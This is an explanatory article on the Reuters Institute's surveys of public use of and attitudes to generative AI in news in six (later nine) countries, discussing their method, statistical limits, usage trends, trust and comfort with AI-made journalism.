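# The Reuters Institute's 2024 six-country survey on public attitudes to generative AI in news

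## How the survey was made and how far its numbers can be trusted

*What Does the Public in Six Countries Think of Generative AI in News?* (2024), by Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, reports on an online survey of 12,217 adults in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. It covers how the public uses generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request), what people expect from it, and how they feel about journalists using it. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, published the report in May 2024, when Nielsen was its director and Fletcher its director of research. Core funding came from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and seed funding from Reuters News, a news agency with a stake in the answers, though the institute wrote the questionnaire itself and put all the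 percentages online.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT about a year and a half before the survey, in November 2022. Fletcher and Nielsen wanted to know whether the public would largely ignore generative AI, as it had blockchain and virtual reality despite heavy promotion, or take it up as it had search engines and social media. Those were hyped too, but billions of people soon used them every day. Earlier surveys had covered attitudes to AI in single countries, including the US, Switzerland and Chile, while Fletcher and Nielsen used one questionnaire in six countries at once. They describe the six as relatively affluent, free and highly connected, with very different media systems, so the results don't show what people think in countries such as India or Nigeria.

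The institute has since repeated the survey twice. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) covered the same six countries, and *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) extended the survey to nine.

### From panel to percentage

YouGov, a polling company, ran the fieldwork and supplied weighted data, which the institute interpreted. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, whose members have volunteered to take surveys. To make each national sample resemble the country, YouGov set quotas for age group, gender, region and political leaning. A quota caps the number of respondents from a group, so if women make up 51% of a country, YouGov looks for about 1,020 women in a sample of 2,000. Weighting then corrects the remaining imbalances. If a region holds 12% of the population but only 10% of the respondents, each answer from that region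 counts 1.2 times. YouGov took its targets from censuses or figures the industry accepts.

| Country | 2024 sample | 2024 field dates | 2025 sample | 2025 field dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2,018 | 9–23 April | 2,010 | 6 June–4 July |
| Denmark | 2,011 | 9–22 April | 2,004 | 6 June–11 July |
| France | 2,056 | 9–22 April | 2,132 | 6 June–15 July |
| Japan | 2,007 | 16–30 April | 2,288 | 9 June–14 July |
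| UK | 2,113 | 28 March–5 April | 2,041 | 5–23 June |
| US | 2,012 | 28 March–5 April | 2,090 | 6–19 June |

Quotas and weights can correct a sample only for the characteristics they cover, and in 2024 and 2025 they did not cover education. As Fletcher and Nielsen point out, online panels tend to attract well-educated people, and ChatGPT use was slightly more common among people with more formal education, so the figures for use are probably a little high. The Reuters Institute's *Methodology* for its early-2026 survey of news consumption does include education quotas in all but five markets.

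### Averages and net scores

Many of the results are six-country averages, in which each country counts about equally regardless of its population. For example, 41% of respondents in Argentina had heard of ChatGPT, as had 61% in Denmark, 55% in France, 56% in Japan, 58% in the UK and 53% in the US, which gives an average of 54%.

The survey has about 2,000 respondents in each country, so Denmark, with about 6 million inhabitants, counts as much in the six-country average as the US, with about 340 million. Weighting the countries by population barely changes the figure for awareness of ChatGPT, which stays close to 54%, but it can change trends considerably. Simon and colleagues put weekly use of generative AI at 18% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. Weighted by population, the same national figures give roughly 23% and 33%. The rise is smaller because the US, which has about half the people in the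 six countries, started high and grew slowly. Either calculation is legitimate, depending on whether one wants to describe a typical country in the group or a typical person.

Net scores need similar care because they hide how many people took neither side. A net score is the percentage giving the positive answer minus the percentage giving the negative one, in percentage points. If 40% expect an improvement and 30% expect things to get worse, the net score is +10, the same as if 15% expect an improvement and 5% expect the opposite. But 30% of people took neither side in the first of these invented results, compared with 80% in the second. This matters here because between a third and a half of respondents chose a middle option or "don't know" on questions about AI's impact. A net score near zero may mean that the public is evenly split or that it has not thought about the matter much, and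 readers need the underlying percentages to tell which.

### Why there is no margin of error

A margin of error describes how far a sample's result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. The formula assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection, but in an opt-in panel that chance is unknown. Some people would never join a panel, and calculations based on those who did can't show how the others would have answered.

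Fletcher and Nielsen give no margin of error and use a rule of thumb instead. They write that differences of 2 percentage points or less are very unlikely to be statistically significant, so they do not usually treat them as meaningful or mention them in the text. Simon and colleagues kept the rule in 2025.

We can get a rough sense of how strict it is by pretending the samples were random and calculating the margins of error for a result near 50%, where they are largest.

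| Group | Respondents | Margin for one figure | Margin for a difference between two such figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six countries | about 12,000 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| One country | about 2,000 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Ages 18–24, all six countries | 1,272 | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Ages 18–24, one country | about 210 | 6.8 points | 9.6 points |

A 2-point threshold is stricter than chance requires for changes in the six-country average, but lenient for comparisons between two countries or between two years in one country. A 3-point gap between France and the UK, for example, would pass the institute's threshold but could still be due to chance. Results for young people in a single country are much less reliable still, and even a 7-point gap between young Danes and young Britons would be weak evidence of a real difference.

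These margins are smaller for rare answers. If 5% of a national sample give an answer, the margin is about 1 point, or about 1.4 for a difference between two such percentages. Margins are larger for net scores, which combine two uncertain percentages. In one country, the invented 40-against-30 result above would have a net score of +10, with a margin of about 3.6 points. Weighting widens all these margins somewhat. They also cover only chance error. If a panel over-represents a certain kind of person, surveying more of its members does not correct that, so 12,000 respondents do not make the six-country average accurate to within a point.

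### What the method misses

Fletcher and Nielsen acknowledge that an online survey under-represents people who are not online, who are typically older, poorer and less educated. The percentages are best read as shares of the online population, which probably differs more from the whole population in Argentina than in Denmark. Opt-in panels also over-represent people who are socially and politically active. Such people may well follow the news more closely than others and have firmer views on how journalists should work. The quota for political leaning does not correct for this, because it balances left and right but not levels of political engagement.

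The answers themselves may also be inaccurate. People misremember what they did last week. They may also adjust their answers to sound respectable, and it is hard to guess whether this raises or lowers reported AI use, since a student might hide using ChatGPT and an office worker might exaggerate it. Some respondents will not know the terms, or will understand them differently from the researchers. Simon and colleagues stress that answers about other people's use of AI need extra caution. Estimates of how often journalists use AI to write headlines, for example, show respondents' impressions of newsrooms rather than newsroom practice.

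The survey can also miss AI that people use without noticing. Fletcher and Nielsen expected respondents to think mainly of standalone products sold as generative AI, and less of features in software they already used. The 2025 survey gives some idea of how much this leaves out. While 34% said they had used a generative AI tool, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated answer in the past week when asked directly about search engines. Even the higher figure depends on people recognising AI answers.

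The wording of the journalism questions also limits what can be concluded from the answers. Most of them, including the 2024 questions on trustworthiness, acceptable topics and labelling, concern news produced "mostly by AI with some human oversight". That phrase describes a story that software largely writes and a person checks, and it excludes far milder uses, such as a reporter having software correct the spelling. Simon and colleagues found that comfort rises steeply as the human share of the work grows, so a negative answer to these questions is not a rejection of all AI in newsrooms. The phrase is also vague, because "some human oversight" could mean an editor who reads every line or one who glances at a sample, and respondents had to decide for themselves what it meant.

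### The later surveys and what they allow

YouGov fielded the second survey between 5 June and 15 July 2025, with 12,565 respondents and the same quotas. The University of Copenhagen, where Nielsen had become a professor, joined as a partner, and Denmark's National Center for AI in Society provided funding. For the third survey, the Reuters Institute announced three more countries, each with its own sponsor: Australia (the University of Canberra's News and Media Research Centre), Finland (the Helsingin Sanomat Foundation) and Norway (the Fritt Ord Foundation). The institute had planned the fieldwork for June 2026, but it ran later. In Norway it ran from 14 August to 28 September, with 2,117 respondents, according to *Flest betaler for KI i Norge* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026), an article in the Norwegian trade magazine *Journalisten*.

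*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a summary in fg-zettelkasten's online collection of notes on research papers, gives the same dates for the whole 2026 survey and about 2,000 respondents per country. It also lists education among the quotas. If that is right, the 2026 samples should over-represent graduates less than the earlier ones did, which would tend to slightly lower the figures for AI use. Actual growth in use between 2025 and 2026 would then be, if anything, a little larger than the published numbers show.

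The safest comparisons over time use the same question and the same six countries, because some of the panel's bias cancels out. If YouGov's respondents are too well educated by a similar amount each year, the measured change will be roughly right even though each year's level is off. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, takes this approach in giving trends for the six countries with past data. Comparing a nine-country average from 2026 with a six-country average from 2024 is unsound because the mix of countries has changed. Denmark made up a sixth of the old average, while Denmark, Finland and Norway together make up a third of the new one. According to Aarli-Grøndalen, Norway has a larger share of weekly AI users than any other country in the survey except Argentina.

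Changes in the questionnaire are a smaller problem. The 2024 survey asked about 14 AI tools and the 2025 survey about 13, including newcomers such as DeepSeek and Manus AI. Only 2% of people used DeepSeek weekly and 1% used Manus AI, so the new list can explain very little of the rise in overall use. Individual products are harder to compare. The 2024 results list one as "Meta AI (LLaMA)", after the model behind it, while the 2025 results list it as Meta AI including the version in WhatsApp and Instagram. Some of the apparent surge in people who had heard of it may come from the more familiar names. The 2025 survey also added "researching a topic" to the list of tasks, so that task has no 2024 figure, and some people may have chosen it instead of a similar option such as answering factual questions.

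The yearly surveys are also more than twelve months apart, with about 14 months between the 2024 and 2025 fieldwork and slightly more between 2025 and 2026. Because the technology is spreading so fast, two extra months are enough to make a "year-on-year" increase look somewhat steeper than it would over twelve months.

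## Who had heard of AI tools and who used them

By spring 2024, 54% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, far more than had heard of any other AI tool. Mostly about 15 to 25% had heard of tools from big technology companies, such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, though no more than 6% in any country had heard of Grok, from the social network X. Few had heard of tools from specialist AI firms. Between 2% and 5% knew Anthropic's Claude, and only 3% of French respondents knew Mistral, which some commentators call France's national champion. Fletcher and Nielsen contrast this with news, where domestic brands dominate most markets.

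Respondents ticked names on a list, so some may have claimed to know a tool because it sounded familiar. YouChat, a chatbot from a small search company, was recognised by 15% in Argentina and 16% in the US, several times the share who recognised Claude. The share who had heard of none of the 14 tools ranged from 19% in Japan and the US to 30% in the UK. Simon and colleagues found that the share who had heard of at least one tool rose from 78% in 2024 to 90% in 2025.

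Many people who had heard of ChatGPT had never used it. The share who had ever used it was 22% in Japan, 27% in France, 28% in Argentina, 29% in the UK, 32% in the US and 35% in Denmark. Among people who had heard of it, about two-thirds had used it in Argentina, compared with about two-fifths in Japan. For Gemini and Copilot, the shares who had ever used them were between 6% and 14%.

Regular use was much rarer. Only 1% of people in Japan used ChatGPT daily, compared with 2% in France and the UK and 7% in the US. Denmark had the highest share of people who had tried it, but more than two in five of them (15% of Danes) had used it only once or twice.

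### Age, work and private life

Men and people with more formal education were slightly more likely to have used ChatGPT, but age mattered far more. The table gives the 2024 averages for the six countries. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Age | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | Once or twice | Ever used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 9% | 18% | 12% | 17% | 56% |
| 25–34 | 6% | 13% | 8% | 15% | 43% |
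| 35–44 | 4% | 8% | 7% | 14% | 33% |
| 45–54 | 3% | 6% | 5% | 13% | 28% |
| 55 and over | 1% | 3% | 2% | 9% | 16% |

The youngest adults were three and a half times as likely as the oldest to have tried ChatGPT, and about nine times as likely to use it every day. Even so, just over half of the young users used it once a month or less.

The age gap was still wide in 2025, when 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a generative AI tool in the past week, against 20% of those aged 55 and over. ChatGPT accounted for most of the difference. Simon and colleagues found a smaller age gap for Gemini and almost none for Copilot, Meta AI and Grok, probably because their makers build them into products that people of all ages already use.

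In 2024 people were somewhat more likely to have used generative AI in their private lives (27%) than at work or school (21%). The gap was widest in Japan, where 23% had used it privately and 12% at work or school. Argentina was the only country where use at work or school was more common (26%) than private use (23%). Fletcher and Nielsen thought this pattern might change if employers adopted the tools, since personal computers and later the internet had spread partly from the office to the home.

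### What people tried the tools for

The 2024 survey asked users what they had tried to do with generative AI, "even if it didn't work". Of all respondents, including those who had never used it, 24% had tried using it to get information and 28% to create media (text, images, sound, video or code).

No single task stood out. For getting information, 11% of respondents had used AI to answer factual questions, 10% to get advice and 8% to summarise a text. For making media, 9% had used it to write an email or letter, 9% to make an image and 5% to write code. Some had played around with it, 11% with making media and 9% with getting information.

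Only 5% of respondents across the six countries had tried using generative AI to get the latest news. The figure was 2% in the UK and Denmark, 3% in France, 5% in Japan, 6% in Argentina and 10% in the US.

Fletcher and Nielsen put the low average down partly to the technology. The free version of ChatGPT had no connection to the web at the time, so it could not supply the latest news. About half of the most widely used news sites also blocked ChatGPT, and in the institute's earlier research it rarely delivered current stories from a named outlet. The American figure may have been higher because Google had been testing AI-written answers in US search results for a year, and some respondents may have counted those. Fletcher and Nielsen add that Americans may have used generative AI more for everything.

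Some of these explanations no longer hold. OpenAI has since given free users of ChatGPT access to web search. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, are no longer limited to a trial in the United States. By March 2026 they were available in every market of the institute's yearly Digital News Report except France, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Google still withholds them from some searches about breaking news. Blocking by publishers is a separate obstacle, because even a chatbot with web access has trouble reporting what is on a site that blocks it.

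### From trying to weekly use

Fletcher and Nielsen wrote in 2024 that generative AI had not yet become part of people's routine internet use, but two years later about half of respondents used it every week.

| Used in the past week, six-country average | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any generative AI tool | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| For getting information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| For answering factual questions | 6% | 11% | 18% |
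| For getting news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The 2024 report's figures of 24% for information and 5% for news count everyone who had ever tried AI for those purposes, so they are not comparable with the weekly figures for later years. The weekly figures for 2024, which Simon and colleagues published a year later, are 11% for information and 3% for news. Weekly use for information rose to 24% in 2025. Comparing that with the 24% who had ever tried AI for information in 2024 would show no growth, even though weekly use more than doubled.

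The 2026 figures also need checking because that survey covered nine countries. Simon says the 51% and the 9% are for the six original countries. Simon describes the 38% only as "across countries", but lists it beside the 2024 and 2025 results. According to fg-zettelkasten's summary, the 2026 report limits its trends to the original six, so the 38% very probably covers the same countries.

Between 2024 and 2025, getting information overtook creating media as a use of AI, although creating media also rose, from 14% to 21%. Most newer uses remained uncommon. Weekly image-making grew from 5% to 9% over the same period, while video and audio stayed at about 3% and 2%. In 2025, 7% of respondents overall and 13% of those aged 18 to 24 used AI for social interaction. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, were not yet widely used in 2026. Across all nine countries, 67% had not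 used one in the past week, and 14% had used one for a real task.

Simon and colleagues calculated that generative AI use grew as much in one year as internet use had in about three years in the same countries around the turn of the century. The comparison makes AI's growth look somewhat more impressive than it was, because going online in 1999 usually meant buying a computer and paying for a connection, whereas most people can open ChatGPT free on a phone they already own.

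Other American surveys also show use rising, but they suggest that Simon's figure of 49% for weekly use in the US may be too high. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports the same percentage from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, up from 33% two years earlier, but Pew's figure appears to include people who use chatbots less than weekly. Pew's figure is also a few months older, which explains part of the implied difference in weekly use because use is growing fast, but an opt-in panel with too many AI users would produce the same pattern.

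According to fg-zettelkasten, daily use in the six countries also rose, from 7% to 16% and then to 28%. Polling by the research group Epoch AI and the company Ipsos found that 19% of US adults used AI at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8% in March, as Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

### Chatbots as a source of news

Use of AI for news tripled in two years, but AI use as a whole also roughly tripled. In each of the three surveys, about one in six weekly users used AI for news, while the share using it to get information rose from about three in five to three in four. If lack of web access had been the main limit on news use in 2024, the share using AI for news would probably have risen once ChatGPT could search the web. It did not, which suggests that most users don't much want news from a chatbot or already get enough elsewhere.

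The Digital News Report 2026, which covers 48 markets, found that 10% used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source of news. The 10% is close to the six-country survey's 9% partly by chance. The Reuters Institute attributes the growth largely to parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, most of which the six-country survey does not cover. Within the six countries, Japan and Argentina accounted for most of the increase between 2024 and 2025.

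The Digital News Report found a wider age gap in the use of AI for news than the 2025 six-country survey did. In the Digital News Report, 17% of the youngest group used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. In the six countries, the figures were 8% and 5%, although young people were three times as likely to use AI at all. Older AI users in those countries were therefore more likely than younger ones to use it for news.

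People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely already. In the Digital News Report, 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Many use chatbots to understand stories as well as to find them. Across 45 markets, 42% of these users asked follow-up questions, 35% got the latest news, 34% had stories summarised and 33% asked how reliable a source was. Among people who used AI for news in the 2025 six-country survey, 48% of the youngest had used it to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of the oldest. Only about 100 respondents aged 18 to 24 used AI for news, so the exact gap is uncertain, but 21 points is too large to be explained by chance alone.

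Publishers worry that readers will stop at the chatbot's answer. In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Most of that difference exists because few people use chatbots for news. In those markets 9% did, so a little over two in five of these users said they always or often clicked through. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people click through.

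### AI answers in search results

Far more people see AI answers in search results than ask a chatbot for news. In 2025, 54% had seen one in the past week, with country figures ranging from 70% in Argentina, 64% in the UK and 61% in the US down to 29% in France, where Google had not introduced AI Overviews. In 2026 the figure was 57%. Simon again says only "across countries", this time without giving earlier figures alongside, so the 3-point increase may reflect the three new countries rather than growth. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes, which is a looser measure than having seen one in the past week.

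Of those who saw AI answers in 2025, 33% said they always or often clicked on the links, 37% sometimes and 28% rarely or never. In 2026, people who used AI for information said it had led them to use both news and search engines less, with a bigger drop for search engines.

### Trust, and why people use AI anyway

In 2024 most people who had used generative AI for information said they trusted what it gave them. Fletcher and Nielsen cautioned that most of the public had never used the tools this way, so the result left out the people likely to be most sceptical. They also noted that more users said they trusted the answers "somewhat" than "strongly".

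Later results support the first caveat. In the Digital News Report 2026, only 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, but the share was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Trust also seems to depend on how people came across an answer. Across the nine countries in 2026, 75% of those who had used AI for factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who had asked for advice and 72% of those who had used it for news. In 2025, only 50% of people who had seen AI answers in search trusted them, and many of these people had not asked for one. Many also said they checked the answers elsewhere when the subject was health or politics.

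High trust among users does not show that the answers are accurate, since disappointed people may stop using the tool and no longer be counted. Users can also trust a tool while noticing mistakes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), another Pew article, reports that 57% of people in the US who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes.

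Asked in 2026 why they used AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and 56% chose the ability to interact in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Simon concludes that trust is not central to why people rely on these systems. The Digital News Report seems to conflict with this, because people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news, and use is higher in countries where trust is higher. The two findings are compatible if trust works as a minimum requirement, so that people avoid a tool they actively distrust but choose one that seems good enough for its speed. Using chatbots may also make people trust them, and a survey that questions different people each year cannot distinguish this from trust leading to use.

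## What people expected AI to do to society and to the news

Few respondents used generative AI regularly in spring 2024, but most expected it to change institutions. Fletcher and Nielsen asked how much it would affect the actions of twelve groups by April 2029. Across the six countries, 72% expected a large impact on social media companies, 66% on the news media and on scientists, 53% on national governments, and 51% on politicians and parties. Only 48% expected a large impact on ordinary people, while 35% expected a small one.

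Fletcher and Nielsen take this to mean that people expect AI to affect them mainly through institutions. That fits the wording of the question, since someone who expects AI to change how hospitals work, but not what patients do, would predict a large impact on healthcare and a small one on ordinary people. Personal experience also seems to matter. Young people, who used the tools most, were much more likely than older people to expect a large impact on ordinary people, whereas age made little difference to answers about the other groups.

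### Trust in responsible use

The 2024 questionnaire also asked whether people trusted different groups to use generative AI responsibly. About half trusted scientists and healthcare professionals. The share who trusted the news media was 12% in the UK, 18% in France, 21% in Denmark, 23% in Japan, and 30% in both Argentina and the US. Trust was lowest for politicians, ranging from 7% in the UK to 21% in the US. Depending on the group and the country, between a quarter and a half of respondents either neither trusted nor distrusted that group or didn't know.

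Trust in social media companies was close to trust in the news media. The percentages were identical in Argentina, France and Japan, and 3 points apart in the UK and the US. Denmark was the only country where the news media had a clear lead (21% against 14%).

Fletcher and Nielsen then combined the two questions. On average, 58% of respondents expected a large impact on a given group, and 33% distrusted it to use AI responsibly. They used these two averages to divide the groups into four categories, shown here with the report's examples.

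| | Distrust below average | Distrust above average |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected impact above average** | Scientists, healthcare professionals | News media, social media companies |
| **Expected impact below average** | Ordinary people, retailers | Government, political parties |

The news media are in the same category as social media companies because many people expect AI to change both, and an above-average share distrusts how both will handle it. The categories are relative because the dividing lines are averages, so some groups would count as distrusted even if the public were far more trusting overall. Healthcare professionals, at 59%, are in the high-impact row by a single point, which is too little to mean much. The news media are securely in that row, at 8 points above the average.

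The chart's use of distrust rather than trust also affects the results. In an average of the national figures, about 24% of people trusted ordinary people to use AI responsibly, barely more than the 22% who trusted the news media. Ordinary people fall into a better category because fewer respondents actively distrusted them.

Neither question has a comparable result from 2025, because Simon and colleagues asked different questions that year. They asked how often respondents thought each group used generative AI, and whether this use would make their own experience of dealing with the group better or worse. About half (51%) thought the news media used it always or often, compared with an average of 41% across all groups. On the second question, the net score was +26 for search engines, +22 for scientists and +18 for healthcare professionals, but −3 for the news media, −6 for national governments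 and −13 for politicians and parties.

Social media companies scored +9, but the change in the question could by itself explain why they appear to have moved well ahead of the news media in the year between the two reports. A person may expect AI to make Instagram more enjoyable and still not trust its owner to use AI responsibly.

The 2024 question on trust treated news outlets as a single group, but the 2025 survey also asked how much outlets would differ in how responsibly they used AI. Of the respondents, 43% expected large differences and 28% small ones. France was the exception, with a nearly even split of 35% and 34%. People with low trust in "the news media" may therefore still trust a particular newspaper or broadcaster.

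In 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten, people were optimistic about the use of AI by scientists, healthcare and AI companies, and pessimistic about its use by governments, politicians, social media and the news media. Social media was new to the second group, though the three new countries or another change of wording may partly explain this. The 2026 survey also divided trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, or roughly whether people think someone is competent, well-meaning and honest. The pessimism came mainly from a belief that these groups are dishonest.

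### Better or worse, for oneself and for society

Respondents also said whether they thought generative AI would make their own lives, and society, better or worse. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for better, neither and worse, in that order. The rest answered "don't know".

| Country | My life, 2024 | My life, 2025 | Society, 2024 | Society, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 41 / 34 / 11 | 49 / 32 / 11 | 44 / 21 / 23 | 46 / 21 / 25 |
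| Denmark | 23 / 49 / 15 | 31 / 44 / 17 | 27 / 34 / 27 | 36 / 31 / 25 |
| France | 20 / 43 / 26 | 24 / 42 / 25 | 18 / 30 / 42 | 20 / 30 / 41 |
| Japan | 27 / 51 / 11 | 37 / 45 / 10 | 34 / 42 / 16 | 42 / 38 / 13 |
| UK | 22 / 40 / 24 | 24 / 36 / 30 | 22 / 23 / 41 | 20 / 20 / 49 |
| US | 37 / 31 / 22 | 33 / 32 / 25 | 36 / 21 / 35 | 30 / 19 / 42 |
| Six-country average | 28 / 41 / 18 | 33 / 39 / 19 | 30 / 28 / 31 | 32 / 27 / 33 |

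Argentina and the US were the only two of the six countries where the largest group of respondents expected AI to make their lives better. The 2024 report's summary reports a plurality with this view in four countries, but that is true only if we exclude everyone who did not take a side. In Denmark, 23% said better and 15% said worse, but 49% said neither. In Japan, a majority said neither.

People were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In 2024, the share of optimists was about the same on both questions, but the average share of pessimists was 18% for "my life" and 31% for society. The share answering "neither" was 13 points lower for society. Many people apparently expected AI to harm society but leave their own lives much the same.

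Simon and colleagues describe the 2025 answers as largely similar to those of the year before, apart from a negative swing in the US on the question about society. That is a fair summary of the averages, but opinion in some countries moved in opposite directions. In Denmark and Japan, the share expecting an improvement grew by 8 to 10 points on both questions. In the UK, the share expecting AI to make society worse grew by 8 points, to 49%. These changes are too large to be explained by chance, and they partly cancel out in the average.

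Early users in the 2024 report rated AI tools fairly well, so Fletcher and Nielsen thought that if later users felt the same, wider use might make public opinion better grounded and somewhat more optimistic. Argentina, Denmark and Japan fit that prediction so far, at least when people are thinking about their own lives. The UK and the US do not. Use grew there too, but pessimism increased, so a lack of contact with AI is not a good explanation for the decline in opinion.

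Younger people were more optimistic than older people in most countries in both years. In 2025, 30% of women and 36% of men expected AI to improve their lives. Simon and colleagues think the gap probably reflects the growing number of harms from AI that fall mainly on women. That is plausible, but the percentages alone are not enough to confirm it.

For 2026, fg-zettelkasten mentions a striking gap in optimism between intense users of AI and people who never use it, but gives no figures. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports Simon's argument that a divide between frequent users and people who never use AI could matter well beyond the tools themselves, since public institutions may make decisions about AI that affect everyone. A gap in optimism would not prove that using AI makes people hopeful, because hopeful people are also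 more likely to try it. Knowing more about AI may even make people less hopeful. In the 2026 survey, among people equally aware of AI tools, those who scored higher on a test of AI literacy used and trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations.

### Hopes for science, doubts about news

Expectations differed widely between areas of life, which the general questions do not show. When Fletcher and Nielsen asked about fourteen areas in 2024, the highest net scores were for science (+44) and healthcare (+36), followed by transport (+26), shopping (+22) and entertainment (+17). Opinion was nearly balanced on criminal justice (+1) and legal rights (−3). It was negative on the cost of living and equality (both −6), news and journalism (−8) and job security (−18).

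The score for news is an average of very different national results. In Argentina (+19) and Japan (+8), more people expected AI to improve news than to make it worse, while the UK scored −35. The average for the five countries other than the UK is only about −3. The UK also had the least trust in the news media to use AI responsibly, which is consistent with its low score.

The question was about generative AI "in" news and journalism, which is broad enough that a respondent might have been thinking of reporters using ChatGPT, websites that mass-produce automated articles, or fake images that reporters have to debunk. The survey's more specific questions give a better idea of what people expected from newsrooms.

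### What people expected of AI-made news

In both 2024 and 2025, respondents said whether news produced "mostly by artificial intelligence with some human oversight" would have more or less of each of eleven qualities than news produced entirely by a human journalist. The table gives the net scores for the six countries.

| Quality | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to make | +33 | +39 |
| Up to date | +22 | +22 |
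| Easier to understand | +8 | +12 |
| Informative | +7 | +8 |
| Entertaining | +2 | +2 |
| Unbiased | 0 | +1 |
| Accurate | −1 | −2 |
| Distinctive | −3 | −4 |
| Relevant to my life | −3 | −5 |
| Transparent | −8 | −8 |
| Trustworthy | −17 | −19 |

Fletcher and Nielsen conclude that the public expects AI to help publishers cut costs but sees "few, if any" ways in which it will help audiences. The first claim is well supported, because "cheaper to make" had by far the highest score. The second is too strong, because more current news benefits readers and had the second-highest score, at +22. "Easier to understand" and "informative" also describe benefits to readers, and their scores were small but positive.

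People seem to have expected AI-made news to be faster and perhaps clearer, but not more trustworthy as a result. Simon and colleagues wrote more mildly in 2025 that "to some extent" people think AI will mainly benefit publishers. Even this is partly interpretation, because nobody asked respondents who would gain from the lower costs. Publishers might keep the savings, or spend them on more reporting or lower prices.

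The low score for trustworthiness is odd given that the scores for accuracy and bias are close to zero. If people mainly feared invented facts or slanted stories, those two scores should also have been clearly negative. They may instead have been thinking about responsibility, such as whether anyone would answer for a mistake or admit how a story was made, which would fit the negative score for transparency. The 2026 finding that pessimism about the news media comes mainly from perceived dishonesty is consistent with this, although that finding concerns the people using AI, not the stories AI produces.

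Expectations differed by country, but less for cost, timeliness, transparency and trustworthiness, the four qualities with the strongest scores. In 2024 the balance of opinion on these four was usually the same everywhere except Argentina. In 2025 people in Japan and Argentina expected AI to improve most of the eleven qualities, while people in the UK expected it to make many of them worse.

Simon and colleagues write that views had hardened since 2024, because some scores moved further from zero and none moved closer. But only two scores moved by more than 2 points, "cheaper to make" (by 6 points) and "easier to understand" (by 4), and neither change is a sign of growing hostility to AI-made news. "Trustworthy" moved from −17 to −19, which is within the institute's own 2-point rule.

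Their reading still has some support. Eight of the eleven scores moved further from zero and the other three did not change, which would be unlikely if the changes were independent. But they are not independent, because the same people answered all eleven items. If somewhat fewer respondents had chosen a neutral answer in 2025, most of the scores would have moved further from zero without anyone changing sides. According to fg-zettelkasten, the 2026 survey found the same broad pattern, with people still expecting AI to make news cheaper but less transparent and less trustworthy.

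### Whether people would pay for it

In 2024, only 8% of people said news made mostly by AI would be more worth paying for than news made entirely by a journalist, while 41% said less, 32% said about the same and 19% didn't know. In the UK, 56% said less, but "about the same" was the most common answer in Argentina and Japan and among people aged 18 to 24 (38%, against 33% who said less).

Respondents were judging the value of AI-made news, and many of them do not buy news at all. According to fg-zettelkasten, only 18% of respondents in 2026 had paid access to news, the same share as had paid access to AI. A subscriber who considers AI-made news less valuable might cancel, or might never notice how the paper makes its stories. Still, Fletcher and Nielsen see a possible conflict between these views and the strategy of the many publishers that have come to rely on subscriptions. AI may make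 an article cheaper to produce, but if readers know it was used and think the article is worth less, the publisher could lose some of the saving through lower revenue.

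## How comfortable people were with AI-made news

People who think AI-made news is worth less money may still be willing to read it. Fletcher and Nielsen asked separately how comfortable respondents were with using news made in each of four ways. The table shows the share who said "very" or "somewhat" comfortable, alongside the 2025 results from Simon and colleagues.

| How the news is made | 2024 | 2024, ages 18–24 | 2025 |
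|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| Mostly by AI with some human oversight | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Mostly by a human journalist with some help from AI | 41% | 49% | 43% |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 58% | 61% | 62% |

Adding human oversight raised comfort by only 7 points in 2024, while giving most of the work to a journalist raised it by another 20. Respondents seem to care more about who makes the news than about whether someone checks it afterwards. This is awkward for news organisations, whose published AI guidelines nearly always promise human oversight.

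Many people did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by journalists. Between a quarter and a third took no side on these questions. This implies that between 53% and 61% were uncomfortable with news made entirely by AI, and between 9% and 17% with news made entirely by journalists.

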